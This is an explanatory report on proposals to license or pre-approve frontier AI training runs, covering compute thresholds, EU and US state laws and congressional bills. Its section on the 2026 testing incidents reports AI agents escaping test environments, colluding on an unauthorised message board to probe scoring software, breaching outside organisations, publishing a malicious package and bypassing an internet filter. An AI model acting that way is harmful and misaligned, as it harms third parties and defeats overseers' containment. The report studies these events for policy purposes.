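# Licensing and pre-approval of AI research: the case for and against requiring declaration before development

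## Declaration, approval and licence: what each requires

Several governments, and some researchers and campaigners, want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to notify the state about certain work, or get its permission, before the work begins. A company that only has to give notice can start even if the regulator objects to the plan, but one that needs permission has to wait and may never start. People arguing about "licensing AI" can easily misunderstand each other unless they specify which requirement they mean and at what stage of development it applies.

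### How an AI system comes into being

The systems in question are general-purpose models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can write prose, fix software and answer questions about chemistry. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Developing one starts with algorithmic research, the search for methods that make models more capable for a given amount of computation. This research produces ideas and code.

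The developer next needs hardware. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes clusters of thousands of leading AI chips, which some developers own and many rent from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The developer then carries out the training run, the computation that produces a model from data, usually over weeks or months. The model's parameters, also called weights, start as random numbers, and the run adjusts them until the program can do useful things. The developer tests the result and may use it inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. The last step is release. Most developers keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model through a website or a paid interface, while others release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run.

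A legal duty can attach at any of these points. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues that rules on release alone come too late for some dangers, since a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before its developer releases it. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary, every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Algorithmic research mostly falls outside such duties. Smith's own scheme starts with the hardware, and the European Union's AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

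### FLOP and compute thresholds

Most of these laws are meant for only a few models, and legislators have mostly chosen to identify them by the total amount of arithmetic used in training. They measure this total in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. (Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure for operations per second, which measures speed.) A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

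A developer can work out the total before the run begins. One way is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each one sustains per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Another is a rule of thumb for the common type of language model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of a word in the training data.

Suppose a firm plans a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. The cluster performs 10^20 operations a second, so the run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP after about 28 hours and 10^26 on the twelfth day.

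Those two marks matter because the main laws use them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models says a model counts as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in July 2026, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more firms each year unless it is raised.

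New York's compute count includes any later training that the developer applies to the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its original training run has ended.

FLOP is a crude guide to danger because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. European law allows for this. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold as posing one. FLOP is still a practical measure because a firm knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, while nobody can yet measure the capabilities of an untrained model.

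### One planned run under five kinds of duty

Suppose the firm with the 10^27 run earns more than $500 million a year and plans to sell the model in both New York and Europe.

Under a duty of declaration, the firm must tell an authority about the planned work but does not need its consent. The EU has such a rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will meet it. An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 112*, justifies the second condition on the grounds that training takes "considerable planning" and developers set the computing power aside in advance. *EU Commission* (2025), by lawyers at Orrick, reads the Commission's guidelines as explicit that notice may fall due before training is complete. Our firm crosses the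 threshold on the second day, but it knew that it would when it booked the chips, so its two weeks probably run from around then.

The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold. The firm can include arguments against the "systemic risk" label. If the Commission rejects them, the firm takes on the testing, incident reporting and security duties that come with the label. Article 52 does not require the Commission's consent for the training run. The duty to notify applies to providers, meaning firms that place a model on the European market, so a firm that trained the same model purely for research might not have to notify the Commission.

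Registration puts the firm itself on an official list. In New York a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* sets out. The statute, in the version that the New York State Senate publishes, asks for the names under which the company trades, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns five per cent or more. Those particulars tell the department who is training frontier models and give it little on which to judge a given run. The state has opened a portal for the purpose, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, among the firms that must register by 1 January 2027. A firm that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, according to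 AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which a company able to afford a 116-day run would hardly notice. (The state can bring enforcement action as well, though a spokesperson would not tell reporters how.)

Prior approval is a rule that work may not begin until the authority consents, and the consent is the licence. Neither New York nor the EU has such a rule, so the example here draws on proposals. Under Smith's scheme, the firm would apply for a development licence before the training run, and the authority could refuse. The firm might have to show that it has secure premises and hardware, controls on access to the weights, a programme against insider threats and a plan for testing the model at regular intervals during training. Smith also allows for a licence that depends on meeting conditions throughout the run, so a bad test result in the third month could stop a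 run that the authority had approved in the first.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026 may belong under this heading, but reports differ on when developers would need federal approval. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), says before deployment, while Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, says before training.

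Under pre-release review, a firm trains its model as it likes, and government examiners study the finished model before the firm offers it to users. Senate bill S. 2938 of 2025 (text on Congress.wiki) would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines starting at $1 million a day for deploying without taking part. Developers would have to take part in the programme, but would not have to pass its tests. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Where examiners can refuse a release, they do so only after the firm has paid for the whole training run and the model exists on its servers.

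Under a prohibition, the firm would have nothing to file. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Whether a 10^27 FLOP run falls under that ban depends on what the resulting model can do, which can't be determined in advance from the FLOP count. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new regulator had rules in place, and the pause alone would very likely force the firm to shelve the run.

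Real laws mix these types. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) examines the four dominant American proposals, which are disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and stresses how malleable these categories are. Smith gives the example of a licence that a firm needs only for deployment but that depends on how safely it trained the model. No official would have approved the training run, but any firm that hoped to sell the model would have to follow the training rules from the first day. Registration is also licensing, whatever the statute calls it, if the office can reject a firm's form and the firm may not work without an accepted one.

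### What a licence can attach to

Smith uses the example of Microsoft, which supplies the data centres where OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Microsoft would hold a licence for the site, while OpenAI would apply for one licence to develop a particular model there and another to release it. Each would cover something the others miss. A site licence covers locks, networks and staff, but little about what the tenant is training. A development licence covers the training, but somebody has to decide where one project ends and the next begins, which is awkward when developers keep training the same model for months after finishing its first version.

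Licensing could also apply to chips, and the United States already licenses some chip exports. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era legal memo, describes export rules that require sellers to get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending advanced chips to China. The memo also raises the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to ration chips at home so that only companies meeting the government's conditions would get them. It calls that use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

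The same export rules include an example of licensing a person. An American needs permission before "supporting" the production of certain chips in China, and support covers any contract, service or job that the person knows may help. This kind of licence attaches to the person, regardless of employer or equipment.

Publication is the hardest case to fit into the export rules. Posting non-public data on the internet can count as an export, but the rules generally don't cover software published without restriction, which includes most free and open-source software. They therefore place few limits on a developer who releases work to everyone, though they can bind one who sends it to a single foreign client. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its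 Mythos and Fable models. If that is right, a licence requirement now applies to the weights of a finished model. The report comes from a small news site and is weak evidence on its own.

### Where the idea came from

The proposals predate ChatGPT. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed ideas for regulating AI research when the systems they worried about were still hypothetical. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer gave four reasons why regulation in advance would be difficult, and much of the argument is still organised around them. AI work is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because the people on a project may live in different countries. It is discrete, because teams can build separate components without knowing what others will later assemble from them. It is opaque, because an outsider may be unable to tell from a finished system how it works.

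Scherer was writing before anyone trained a model on a hundred thousand chips. A cluster of that size is a large industrial site, so training runs on it are much less discreet than he supposed. Algorithmic research still fits his description fairly well, which is one reason most later proposals focus on training runs.

The United States briefly tried declaration. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models, covering their training, security and test results. The department had begun requesting these reports by the end of January 2024, according to the memo from the Institute for Law & AI. Because the order covered intent, the duty to report could apply before development began. The order has since been rescinded.

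### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get approval before a training run. American federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and the bills that would make some of them compulsory have not become law, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Mills adds that the June 2026 order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment. California's act has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These state acts require filings, published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, outside audits. The EU requires notice. Some other country may still require approval. China, South Korea and the United Kingdom have their own rules, and each would need to be checked.

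## The case for government approval before a training run

Most product safety law applies when a company sells something. People who want governments to approve large training runs argue that this is too late for AI, because a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company that made it. They add that some of this harm would be permanent, that the developer would bear only a small part of it, and that a developer who held back alone would fall behind its rivals. They conclude that somebody outside the company must be able to block a training run before it begins.

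The first full statement of the case was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group of 24 authors that included some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper describes three problems that set frontier models apart from ordinary software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a company cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available, and models spread quickly. The paper defines a frontier model as one that could have dangerous abilities, because many of the precautions it proposes have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. Its examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The authors thought the models of 2023 did not yet seem capable of such things.

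Their recommendation was more cautious than many later ones. They put safety standards, registration and reporting first, then raised the option of licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". They therefore treated approval before training only as a possibility. They also suggested that developers assess the risks of a run before starting it, and warned that regulators could stifle innovation or move too slowly.

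### Ways a model can do harm before release

Theft is the most obvious way a developer could lose control of a model before launch. Anyone who copies the file of weights, or gets it from an employee who leaks it, has the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation and reports that no company had reached the third level in September 2024. At that level, a developer could probably hold off criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The top levels are for defence against states. This evidence is two years old and covers companies' security, so it doesn't show how often thefts succeed. It does support the idea that a model is exposed from the day its weights exist, which may be months before launch.

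A company can also do harm by using its own model. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reports that frontier models now write their own internal code. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the news agency that the models are getting harder to oversee as they get more powerful. A model used inside a company may have access to source code and computing clusters that customers would never get, so a bad mistake there could do harm even if the model has not been released.

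Testing is the route for which there is now direct evidence.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model set up to act on a computer by itself, for instance by running programs and sending messages.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

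Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the company did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that this happened during a training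 run. It is therefore the incident most directly relevant to the argument for approving runs, though it is the mildest of the three.

These events confirm part of the first premise, that models a company has not yet offered to anyone can reach and damage outsiders' systems. This happened at two of the leading developers within a few months. The damage was small compared with what supporters of licensing fear, and most of it looks repairable. The argument that a model in testing could cause a catastrophe still has to rest on the capabilities of future models.

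Would a licence have prevented any of it? An outright refusal would have, but an official would have had to predict, before training began, that the finished agents would break out of a test and co-operate in an attack. OpenAI did not predict it even when it had the agents in front of it. (Whether a regulator could do better with a system that does not exist yet is a large question of its own.)

Conditions attached to a licence look more useful. The authority could have approved the run on condition that outside engineers first tried to break out of the test environment, and that someone monitored network traffic during hacking tests. A duty to report escapes promptly would have helped less, because OpenAI could not report escapes it had not noticed.

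Better containment would have prevented the same harm without a licence. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and a correct configuration would have kept its models off other people's systems. Much the same is true of OpenAI's test environment. A government could instead impose a containment standard on every developer and fine those that fall short.

Supporters of licensing can answer that OpenAI had strong reasons to get containment right after July. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Yet ten weeks after the first escape, another agent got through a filter. This is decent evidence that a company should not be the only judge of its own containment, but weaker evidence for approving *training runs*. After July, the obvious place to inspect is where a company tests its agents. An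 inspector could do that under a site licence, of the kind Smith proposes for data centres, without assessing the next model.

A review of models just before release would have come too late to prevent any of the three incidents. It could even make such escapes more common, because a law that requires more hacking tests gives agents more chances to escape, unless it also covers the test site.

### Permanent harm, unpaid costs and rivals

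The claim about permanence rests partly on how software spreads. A company can shut down a website but cannot recall a file that others have copied. Anderljung and colleagues warned for this reason that models can spread without their safeguards. If a thief publishes the weights of a model that can help make a weapon, a later fine or court order cannot take that ability away from the people who have copied them.

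Some supporters fear a much larger loss. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking to the Associated Press, compared the companies' project to Russian roulette. Numbers like Amodei's are personal judgements, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, because a government can approve a delayed run later but can't undo a disaster. Delay can cause permanent losses too. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the strictest bill now before Congress, hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and patients could die waiting for them.

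The next premise is a standard piece of economics. Anderljung and colleagues say that society needs guardrails against the "negative externalities" of innovation, meaning costs that fall on people other than the innovator. Suppose that a training run would bring a firm $5 billion in profit and carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected harm is then

0.01 × $2,000 billion = $20 billion

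which is four times the profit. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is at most

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

and a firm that cares only about money goes ahead. (The numbers are invented, and a full reckoning would add the run's benefits to customers and everyone else, which might tip the balance back.)

For smaller harms, this premise does not favor prior approval over other remedies. A court can make the firm pay damages, or a law can require it to buy insurance, and the firm will then take the cost into account. Approval has an advantage only where the possible harm is much larger than anything the firm could pay, because the threat of damages cannot then make the firm take the whole loss into account. The threat of prison for executives is another way to influence firms in such cases, and some of the bills include it.

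The last premise is that competition discourages caution. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a competitor that launches first. If the law makes every developer wait for approval, a cautious one loses less ground to its rivals. Events in 2026 suggest that this pressure is real but doesn't always prevent caution, since OpenAI paused some work in August and paused work more broadly after the September escape. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and supporters of approval argue that somebody should be able to impose a pause beforehand.

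A national licence can create equal competitive conditions only among firms within that nation's jurisdiction. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If he is right about the race, the same race that supports the case for a licence at home gives China's competitors a reason to avoid one. Supporters therefore need either a treaty or leverage over foreign developers.

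### From notice to approval

Belfield proposes both such a hold and a way for governments to introduce approval in stages. He starts from a problem that Anderljung and colleagues had described, which is that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. He calls this "untenable" where the model could cause serious harm or be stolen. His plan therefore relies on compute thresholds.

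In his plan, a company first has to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models become more capable, this requirement could expand into a compulsory risk assessment. The company would describe the capabilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the weights and how it will test the model, and outside assessors would respond. The company might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those operators write for nuclear power plants.

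Approval comes last, and regulators would grant it only if they were satisfied that the risks were low. If they were unsure, the company could not start the training run. Belfield points out that regulators already require this kind of approval for certain high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

Like Smith, he keeps a separate approval step for release. After training, officials could review independent test results and require further tests, safeguards or training before the company offers the model to the public.

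Belfield thinks the burden of approval would be modest. Only a few companies can afford a frontier run, they do one or two a year, and they already plan each one at length and assess its risks. He expected a single run to cost billions of dollars before long, so paperwork would add relatively little to the cost. He doesn't estimate the cost of delay, but a developer that has booked 100,000 chips loses money every day they stand idle.

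He would enforce the plan through the supply of chips. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier run, and a country without an approved system of regulation could not import them. This is how he would deal with foreign rivals, and it depends on a few suppliers continuing to dominate the market. He acknowledges that a rule based on large clusters would miss the work that matters if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, or if developers learned to spread a run across many sites.

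After Belfield wrote in September 2024, President Trump rescinded the Biden order on reporting, which took the United States from the first stage of Belfield's sequence back to none. Belfield also lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that use the amount of computation to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Such a threshold can trigger either a duty to notify or a duty to get a permit, so it does not show whether the drafters want permits for research.

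### Who would file, and who could refuse

American legislators and campaigners have used this argument to propose quite different rules. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licence for training itself. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, describes another bill that a group of senators was negotiating in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that same month.

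| Proposal | Threshold | Before training | Before release | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence | Licence for each application | Independent commission | No figures |
| S. 5616 | Above 10^26 | No consent needed | Notice and test results; official may forbid release | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
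| S. 2938 | Above 10^26 | No consent needed | Compulsory testing programme | Energy Department runs the tests | At least $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, 2026 | "Most advanced" models | No consent reported | Government may block release | Not settled | None reported |
| Sanders and Casar | 10^25, adjusted yearly | Plan filed; probably authorisation too | Final approval | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison |

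The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matters in practice. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need a licence to train a model of that size today under ControlAI's rule, but neither of the two older Senate bills would cover it.

Under ControlAI's proposal, an applicant for a licence would have to present detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including a way to shut it down. A commission would decide whether to grant the licence. The President would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the commission. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down.

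Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need their own licence. A hundred chips at 10^15 operations a second each would reach that limit, but they would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The limit is so far below the size of a frontier cluster that it makes sense mainly as a way to stop developers from splitting a run among small sites, and it would cover many operators who have nothing to do with frontier models.

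The brief also contains bans that apply at any size. One covers "environmental breakout", where a system escapes its designated environment or gets into outside networks, as happened in the July incidents. Another would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read strictly, it could cover some of the coding work that developers already give to their models.

S. 5616, a 2024 bill, would mainly regulate the release of AI models, with some duties during training. A developer could start building a covered model without anyone's consent, but during development it would have to follow federal standards for adversarial testing and for protecting the weights, and report on how it had done so. Before release, it would have to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. An Under Secretary of Commerce could then open a review, with 90 days to finish it, and could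 forbid release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary, each with its own 90-day limit, so all three stages could take about nine months.

If the Under Secretary does nothing, the firm may release the model. The prison term of up to ten years applies only to people who knowingly deploy a model after an official has forbidden it, so it could not apply to a training run. The bill has two gaps that matter for harm before release. It defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, which excludes internal use. It also covers a model only if it is "accessible to users in the United States", so a model that the firm keeps to itself may not be covered, unless the firm's employees count as users.

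The owner of a very large data centre would also have to report its location. The cut-off is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is a thousand times ControlAI's figure and about the capacity of a cluster of 100,000 leading chips. The bill authorises $50 million for the new office.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, uses the same definition of deployment, but some of its duties apply before release. It counts a person who is "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, and every developer must hand over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, including code, training data and weights. A developer that refuses faces the daily fine even if it has released nothing. The department might therefore be able to ask about a run that was only just starting, although the text is unclear because it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the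 threshold. The department could not forbid the run in either case.

S. 2938 is more relevant to the July incidents than the other older bill, S. 5616, which limits its evaluations to weapons and cyber risks. S. 2938 defines a loss-of-control scenario to include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, and it would have the testing programme recommend ways to contain such systems. Its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, leave licensing for later. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

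In 2026, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks that Stan describes. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A duty of care addresses damage that developers cause but don't pay for, and it could in principle cover a model still in testing. Under the reported terms, the government's power to block a model would begin only at release.

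**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** is the only one of the four congressional proposals that would regulate the decision to train. The Los Angeles Times and Wilkins disagree about when firms would need approval, but much of the disagreement disappears if the bill requires more than one kind of permission. Roll Call describes rules under which firms would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and a separate approval for each model before deployment. Most likely, a firm would need authorisation to do this work at all and would file a plan for each new model.

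It is less clear whether the department could reject a plan. If it could, a particular run would need prior approval, not just a declaration. Either way, being able to withdraw an authorisation would give the department a good deal of power over the plan.

The Standard reports in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* that the proposed initial pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying an unreleased one. Those terms would have stopped the run in which the September escape happened. They might not have stopped the July test, since a company can test a model it has already trained without modifying it.

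The bill's ban might cover models that already exist. Besides superintelligence, it applies to systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the capacity to get into secured systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria for superintelligence itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown that capacity. On that reading, the ban is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

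The penalties are the heaviest of the five. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and Tom's Guide reports that they could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Speaking to Roll Call, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

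### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Congress has passed none of them. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Two days later, Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) that a Republican objection had blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Sanders and Casar bill remains in committee in both chambers.

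Voters then gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This helps the bill's supporters less than the margins suggest. All pending bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. President Trump opposes sweeping oversight, and his executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing before release, a milder measure than approval before training.

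Some Democrats want to restrict advanced AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal guardrails are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. Senate leaders have been vaguer. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation", and Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

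The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, probably has the best claim of any bill to support from both parties. It had 11 co-sponsors by November. The bill calls for incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike S. 5616 and S. 2938, it would therefore let the government halt a training run or the use of a model in-house. A company could still begin training without asking, and officials could intervene only if they learned of the danger in time. The break-in at Hugging Face, though serious, might not have met such a high standard.

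Even that bill's coalition is uncertain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill, adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte. In early December the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas on its list were federal safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules, with some lawmakers also wanting a "kill switch", but they did not include a licence to train.

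## The case for restricting the research itself

Training licences cover only runs above a chosen size, and better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous too, as Belfield conceded. Some researchers expect this to happen too soon for licensing to work on its own. They want governments to restrict algorithmic research as well, so that in some areas nobody could lawfully test a new idea, publish it or teach it.

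Their argument starts from a short calculation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time before a smaller run can reach that level is then

years = log(old run ÷ new run) ÷ log(r)

If a government requires a licence above 10^26 FLOP and the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer can match a model at that threshold about two years later with 10^25 FLOP and no licence. The government can lower the threshold, but then it has to license many more firms and look for much smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible end to this trend, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments can probably no longer control AI through computing power.

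### How fast the required computation is falling

In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Two different methods give similar results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and divides out the falling cost of hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works backwards from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though one step relies on only two model families.

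Other methods give very different estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that matched an older one with less computation, but calls this method "quite unreliable". The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run to reach each level of ability, then averages the results with subjective weights. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, holding training data and model size fixed.

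| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times (2 to 400) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

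The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level of ability that somebody else has already reached, which is easier partly because a follower can train its model on a stronger model's output (distillation). A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post argued that 60 was too high for catching up and 3 too low, because estimates based on the first stage of training leave out distillation and later training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a ban on new algorithms alone would leave much of that gain unrestricted.

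Small runs might not catch up at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that some of the most important inventions help large runs far more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability* breaks down that result. Of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2,700 depends on scale, so a developer who had stayed small throughout would have gained only about 2.6-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have looked much smaller if nobody had been building larger runs. A cap on training might therefore slow algorithmic progress by itself, which would weaken the case for also restricting research. But the finding covers only the first stage of training, so it doesn't show how much a small developer can gain from distillation and better data.

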